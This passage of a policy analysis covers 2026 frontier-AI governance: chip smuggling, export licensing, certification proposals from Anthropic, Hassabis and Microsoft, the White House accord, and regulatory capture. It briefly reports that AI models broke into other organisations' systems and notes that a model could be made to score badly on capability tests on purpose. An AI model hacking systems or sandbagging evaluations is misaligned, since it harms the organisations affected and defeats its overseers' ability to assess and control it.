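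Estimates of how many chips are smuggled are rough. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which supports the Chip Security Act, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 H100s, slightly more than the 29,000 needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The true number was probably smaller, since smugglers charge a premium, and the chips may have gone to many buyers. FDD Action also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

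Federal investigators uncovered networks that had moved over $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, according to the financial site Parameter. That is only about a sixth of the amount the Financial Times reported for a single quarter.

The controls are still useful despite smuggling on this scale. Smuggled chips cost more, and their owners can't easily get support from the manufacturer. Because frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, a developer also has to keep buying chips to stay near the frontier. But a safety rule with a fixed threshold needs tighter control than a policy meant to slow a rival down, because a few tens of thousands of smuggled chips would be enough for one uncertified training run, even if they would hardly change the balance between two countries.

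### Chinese chips as an alternative

Refusing to sell chips is a weak threat if the buyer can get comparable ones elsewhere. Chris McGuire, a former American official, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027 (FDD Action, 2026). On those figures, a buyer would need 50,000 of Huawei's best chips now, or 170,000 in 2027, to match 10,000 of the best American ones, plus extra electricity and networking.

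The work of running a finished model for customers is easier to spread over slower chips than the work of training a new one. A Chinese developer could therefore serve its customers on Huawei's chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training.

Developers may be able to cross a fixed threshold with slower chips, and Huawei's Horinger site already has the capacity for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. American controls can therefore keep Chinese developers behind the frontier but probably can't keep them below the thresholds in current laws. The controls are more effective against countries that make no advanced chips, at least until Huawei has enough chips to export in large numbers.

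### If the condition were a safety certificate

The bureau could add a safety condition to the 2024 programme with few changes. It already had the power to limit how much computing an approved data centre supplied to particular companies, so it could forbid the data centre to supply more than a set amount to any developer without a certificate. The data centre would ask for the certificate before a large run began. Half-yearly reports would be too slow on their own, because a customer could start a 100-day run on 1 January and finish in April, three months before the report was due.

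Changing who does the judging would be harder. The officials who vet data centres check who might get hold of the chips, not whether a developer has tested its models properly. To judge that, they would need certifiers they trusted and a way to accredit them.

The condition would also influence only those who could get chips by meeting it. Developers in Malaysia or Brazil would have a strong reason to seek a certificate, but Chinese developers whom the United States would refuse anyway would not. To influence Chinese companies, Washington would have to offer them chips in return for certification, which would undercut the purpose of the present controls. Other governments might also doubt that the certificate was about safety. The H200 decision showed that a president can relax a security control as part of a commercial arrangement, and a safety condition could be bargained over in the same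 way.

The Commerce Department could probably impose such a condition abroad without a new law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it require licences for exports from the United States, re-exports between other countries and transfers within them. The department justified the 2024 rule partly by the danger that advanced models could help people develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The same reasoning would support requiring a certificate that dealt with those dangers, but a requirement concerning users' emotional dependence on chatbots would be much harder to defend on grounds of national security or foreign policy.

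Export licensing would not cover an American company training on chips in the United States, because those chips have not been exported. Colossus 2, in Memphis, would be exempt, while a far smaller data centre in Malaysia would not. Congress would have to pass a separate law to make domestic use of chips depend on a certificate.

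## The United States in 2026: proposals for a certifier and a voluntary accord

Congress has not required developers to be certified before training models on chips inside the United States. During 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to volunteer for testing and later for outside audits, while several of the largest companies published their own plans for a certifier. By December six companies had promised to hire auditors before the end of the year, but had not promised to account for their chips.

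### The June order and an unpublished rulebook

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the consultancy ML Strategies summarises as a voluntary pre-release framework for frontier models. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to a model before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is enough for only the quickest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

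The order also ruled out mandatory licensing, so officials could not make passing the tests a condition of release. That fitted the administration's wider policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order beside earlier ones that removed Biden-era rules and opposed laws that differ from state to state. But an executive order binds only the executive branch, so Congress could still pass a licensing law.

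Officials spent two months working out the details and presented them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others on 4 August. The companies agreed, but the administration decided not to publish the result. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from other reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The accord covers closed models (those that outsiders can't download) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. Neither condition had a clear definition. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that the government may classify, so a developer may not be able to tell in advance whether its model is covered.

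Companies hand over a version that is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the government reportedly keeps the model in a high-security environment and limits the developer's staff from using it. This would restrict internal use, but only for the last month before release. Nolan notes that one of the models in OpenAI's recent hacking incidents was unreleased, and a developer could use such a model internally for months before the review began.

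Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, also objected to the secrecy, because the public can't hold companies to rules it hasn't seen. Thierer's label seems premature, since a developer could decline the review and release its model anyway. It would be more accurate if large customers began to require reviewed models.

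### Anthropic's framework

In June Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which asks governments, mainly Congress, to require outside evaluation. The requirement would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The financial test would exclude far more companies than the compute test. Renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which any company with $500 million in AI revenue could afford. The compute test mainly separates companies that train large models from those that build products on other companies' models. The spending test usefully adds to the revenue test in the state laws by covering a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing. A startup that spent $140 million on a run of 10^26 FLOP would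 still be exempt unless its total research spending passed $1 billion.

Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that makes any of the other three worse. Every six months they would publish a report on these risks, which would also cover models used only inside the company if those models were substantially riskier than the public ones. Each year they would also "certify" that they had followed their own safety framework. In the terms used for organic farms, this is a first-party assessment, although false statements would bring civil penalties.

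The third-party assessment would start within six months of the law's passage. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models, and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review, including a judgement on whether the developer had redacted too much. METR has done much of this at Anthropic by invitation, but under such a law a developer could not simply decline to be evaluated.

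Anthropic offers several options for stopping a dangerous model instead of choosing one. In one version, an agency could act on four grounds:

- the developer had not completed and published its reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

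The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, Congress could make the agency go to court first, or forbid it from acting on its own view of the risk.

That last safeguard would give the evaluator a great deal of power. If a qualified evaluator with good access concluded that a model posed a low risk, the agency could do nothing, even if its own scientists had strong evidence that the model could help someone make a pathogen. If the evaluator found a high risk, the agency could ask for a ban. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.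 Congress would be unwise to adopt the limit on the agency's discretion without random assignment.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single certifier for the whole industry. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA examines its members and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

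The AI version would have independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. It would write and run the tests, with federal agencies and the national laboratories helping to run those that involved national security. It would replace the tests about every quarter as models became too capable for them. At first it would consult developers about the tests, but later it would write them without developers' input and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

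A model would count as frontier if it scored high enough on benchmarks chosen by the body. The rule would apply to open and closed models from any country, and exempt those that scored lower. It would cover small but dangerous models that a compute threshold misses, provided that the benchmarks measure the right abilities. As with other capability tests, a developer can't be sure in advance whether its model will be covered, and could make it do badly on purpose. Hassabis thinks companies would want the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab", which may be true of those that sell to large businesses.

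Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, the same period as in the June order. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, so a pass would work as a licence. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

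A model would need a pass only for release to the American market, so a company could train a powerful model and use it for its own research without one. Hassabis also leaves out a part of FINRA's work that would help address this gap. FINRA collects trading records from exchanges and brokers and searches them for misconduct, so it doesn't have to rely on what each firm reports about itself. For AI, the equivalent records would come from chip sellers and cloud companies.

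OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework, and Sam Altman has suggested an international forum that would certify countries and companies. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues designed would certify only countries. A forum that also certified companies could catch a national regulator's mistakes, but only if it saw company secrets, and it would have as much difficulty as the International AI Organization in refusing the United States a certificate.

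### Regulatory markets and the FRONTIER Act

Other proposals would use several competing certifiers instead of one. The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcome it wanted and license private firms that could show they can achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. The firms would compete on price and method, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome.

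Hadfield and Clark argued that governments lack the money and expertise to write detailed rules for such a fast-changing technology. A private regulator could pay engineers well and profit from inventing a better test. Elected officials would set the limits and no company could opt out, unlike under ISO/IEC 42001.

The arrangement depends on governments being able to measure the outcome. They can measure car crashes because there are many every day. Suppose that a government will accept one AI catastrophe per 1,000 years of a developer's operation, and that a bad private regulator lets its clients run ten times that risk. If the regulator oversees ten developers for ten years, there is a 37% chance that none of them will have a catastrophe, and it will look excellent. The government would have to judge it on indirect evidence such as test results and near misses. Judging that evidence takes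 much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary, and the 737 MAX crashes showed what can happen when a regulator has too little of it.

Frontier AI may also have too few developers for private regulators to compete much for clients. If three regulators shared six developers equally, each would get half its income from each client and would find it hard to refuse to certify either.

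American legislators have taken up a version of the idea, called "independent verification organisations". The government would accredit these organisations, and they would verify that developers met the standard. A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to take part, such as legal protection. An early version of SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have given a certified developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That is a strong incentive, but if a lax certifier missed a danger, its certificate could also make it harder for victims to sue. Anthropic argues that complying with a federal scheme should not protect a developer from state liability law at all.

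The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill, would bring verification organisations into federal law and put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. In response to the unpublished August framework, Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argued that the work belongs where people can see and question it, not "buried inside the national security apparatus" (quoted in Nolan).

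### The White House accord

Pressure for stronger action grew over the summer as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. On 29 September, opponents in Congress blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. The same day, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

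The text fits on one page, followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems.
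2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use much the same structure to manage financial risk. This structure has an advantage over pre-release testing because controls that operate during training can cover a model the company never sells. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

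Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon are two of the world's largest compute providers, so their signatures would have mattered more than almost any others to an accord under which cloud companies reported on their customers.

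The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the effort. A company that lied to customers about its audit might face a lawsuit or a consumer-protection case, but one that openly abandoned the accord would break no law.

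Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when the companies had just disclosed hacking incidents. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. The accord may help most by having all six companies make the same promises at once, so that each can see whether its competitors keep them.

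The voluntary accord was also easier to agree on than a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was "elusive" and that technical progress had made obsolete the solutions in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how and when it would introduce technical controls. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's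 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

These deadlines are short by the standards of AI regulation. Illinois, for example, won't require its first audits until 2028. But the companies have promised only to hire an auditor, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

The published commitments also leave open most of what would determine the quality of the audits, including who qualifies as an auditor, how much access the auditor gets, who pays, and whether the public will see any findings. A company could give its auditor the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic. Or it might argue that the firm that already audits it for ISO/IEC 42001 is an independent external auditor that checks whether its controls work. Both could fit the wording of the accord, though the first would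 reveal far more.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because an auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the minimum standards. Those standards are internal and could differ between companies. If Google's were stricter than SpaceX's, a clean audit would mean more at Google than at SpaceX. The regular meetings on common standards could resolve these differences, as could the joint standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan, but neither has a deadline.

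If an auditor finds a serious failing, the report goes to the company's board committee, which is supposed to make sure managers fix the problem. A determined committee could delay a release, but the accord gives nobody outside the company that power.

### Microsoft's proposal

In December, Microsoft, which had not signed the accord, called for stronger measures than the accord's in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). It proposed that the law require government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by the developer and by qualified third parties. Governments would also set safety standards and place increasingly strict limits on AI systems that carry out AI research with little human direction.

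Microsoft also wants know-your-customer checks on anyone who obtains "frontier-scale compute". Providers would identify the customer, find out who ultimately controls the access, and then watch for signs of misuse or evasion. Legislation passed in advance would let governments respond to extreme dangers with a series of measures, up to restricting access to computing power.

Microsoft's proposal comes closer to the full scheme than anything else the companies proposed in 2026. It includes compulsory tests, checks on customers by compute providers, and a way to withhold computing. To connect these parts, providers would have to ask whether a customer's model was subject to testing and whether its developer was complying. Microsoft presents the customer checks mainly as protection against misuse, so a respectable developer that skipped its tests might still pass the checks easily. As a large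 cloud company, Microsoft would have to do much of this checking itself, which makes its support more credible.

### Would any of them monitor computing?

| | August framework | Anthropic | Hassabis | Microsoft | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national-security risk | Developers above 10^25 FLOP with high AI revenue or research spending | Models above set benchmark scores | The most advanced models | Six signatories |
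| Who tests | Federal officials | The developer and an independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal help | The developer, third parties and the government | The developer and an outside auditor |
| Who can block a release | Nobody | An agency or a court | The standards body, once passing is compulsory | The government | Nobody outside the company |
| Who pays | Not public | Possibly a pooled or government fund | Mostly the industry | Governments would invest in testing | Not specified |
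| What happens to a developer that stays out | Nothing | Fines, possibly a ban on releases | Nothing at first, later exclusion from the US market | It would be breaking the law | Nothing |
| Role of computing | None reported | Decides who is covered | None in deciding who is covered | Customer checks and possible limits on access | None |

Of these proposals, only Microsoft's includes monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing. Anthropic's uses training compute to decide which developers are covered, but doesn't ask chip owners or cloud companies to report anything that would confirm a developer's figure. It would also forbid evaluators from disclosing confidential details such as a model's size or cost, which outsiders could use to estimate the model's training compute. Evaluators could still raise a discrepancy with the developer or the agency.

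The difference matters when a developer does not report a model. Suppose a large developer trains one with 10^26 FLOP in its own data centre, uses it only for internal research, and leaves it off the list it gives its auditor. Under the accord, the auditor would have no outside records to compare with the list. Hassabis's standards body would not learn of the model, because the developer never releases it. Anthropic's framework would make the omission illegal if it led to a misleading risk report, and would protect an employee who revealed it, but someone would have to come forward. Microsoft's customer checks might not help either, because the developer rented no computing power.

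The accord treats Nvidia like the other five signatories, as a company with models to control, but Nvidia could also have helped to monitor chips. It knows roughly how many it has sold to each large customer, and its location tool already collects reports from some foreign data centres. An auditor with access to Nvidia's sales records could check whether a developer had left any chips out of its accounts, although Google could still train on chips of its own design.

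### Regulatory capture

Smaller and open-source developers fear that the largest companies are shaping rules that will entrench their own position. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing. The framework seems to leave out models that anyone can download, which spares their developers a review but could lead customers to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Some companies with open models didn't know whether they could submit them voluntarily.

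Supporters of the company proposals can reply that high thresholds exempt small developers and that Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board. Anthropic would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court. These measures address the cost of compliance fairly well, but they do less about the advantage of official approval, which a startup might need to win customers long before it crossed any threshold. Letting smaller developers volunteer for the same tests at a subsidised price would help.

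Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Zuckerberg was the accord's chief architect, according to the people who spoke to Politico, and Huang helped win support for it among the other guests. The Straits Times reported that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. None of this proves that the companies bought lenient treatment, and Trump had opposed AI regulation for other reasons, mainly competition with China. But the companies covered by the accord drafted it, and it has no penalty for violations, as one would expect of captured rules.

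Zuckerberg replied that the accord is "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Developers know most about how their models work, and a rule written without them could easily require the wrong tests. The same companies have also asked for more than the accord gives. Anthropic wants an agency that can seek to block releases, and Hassabis wants compulsory tests. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Congress will probably have more influence than the signatories over whether the accord leads to a law or becomes a reason not to pass one.

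### Who should pay

Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the standards body's money, because the body would need to buy a lot of computing for its tests and hire people whom AI companies pay very well. This could lead it to go easy on its funders, and FINRA's record gives some support to that worry. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that it had failed to act on warnings, some of them years old, about a $7 billion fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose money comes from taxpayers and market fees and is controlled by Congress, also missed chances to stop Stanford, so industry money was probably not the main cause of FINRA's failure.

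A compulsory levy also puts less pressure on the body than a fee puts on an auditor, because the developer must pay no matter what the body concludes. The pressure is greatest while membership is voluntary, as it would be at first under Hassabis's plan, because an unhappy company could leave and stop paying. With so few frontier developers, losing one might cut the body's budget by a fifth.

Anthropic suggests funding evaluators with government money or a common industry fund, and would eventually like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations itself. Public funding would take the budget out of the developers' control, but Congress and the president could cut it for their own reasons. A levy set by law seems the safest of these options, because neither the companies nor a single year's budget could end it. Without waiting for a levy, the six signatories could put their audit money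 for 2027 into a shared fund now and let someone else assign the auditors, which would be better than each company paying its own.
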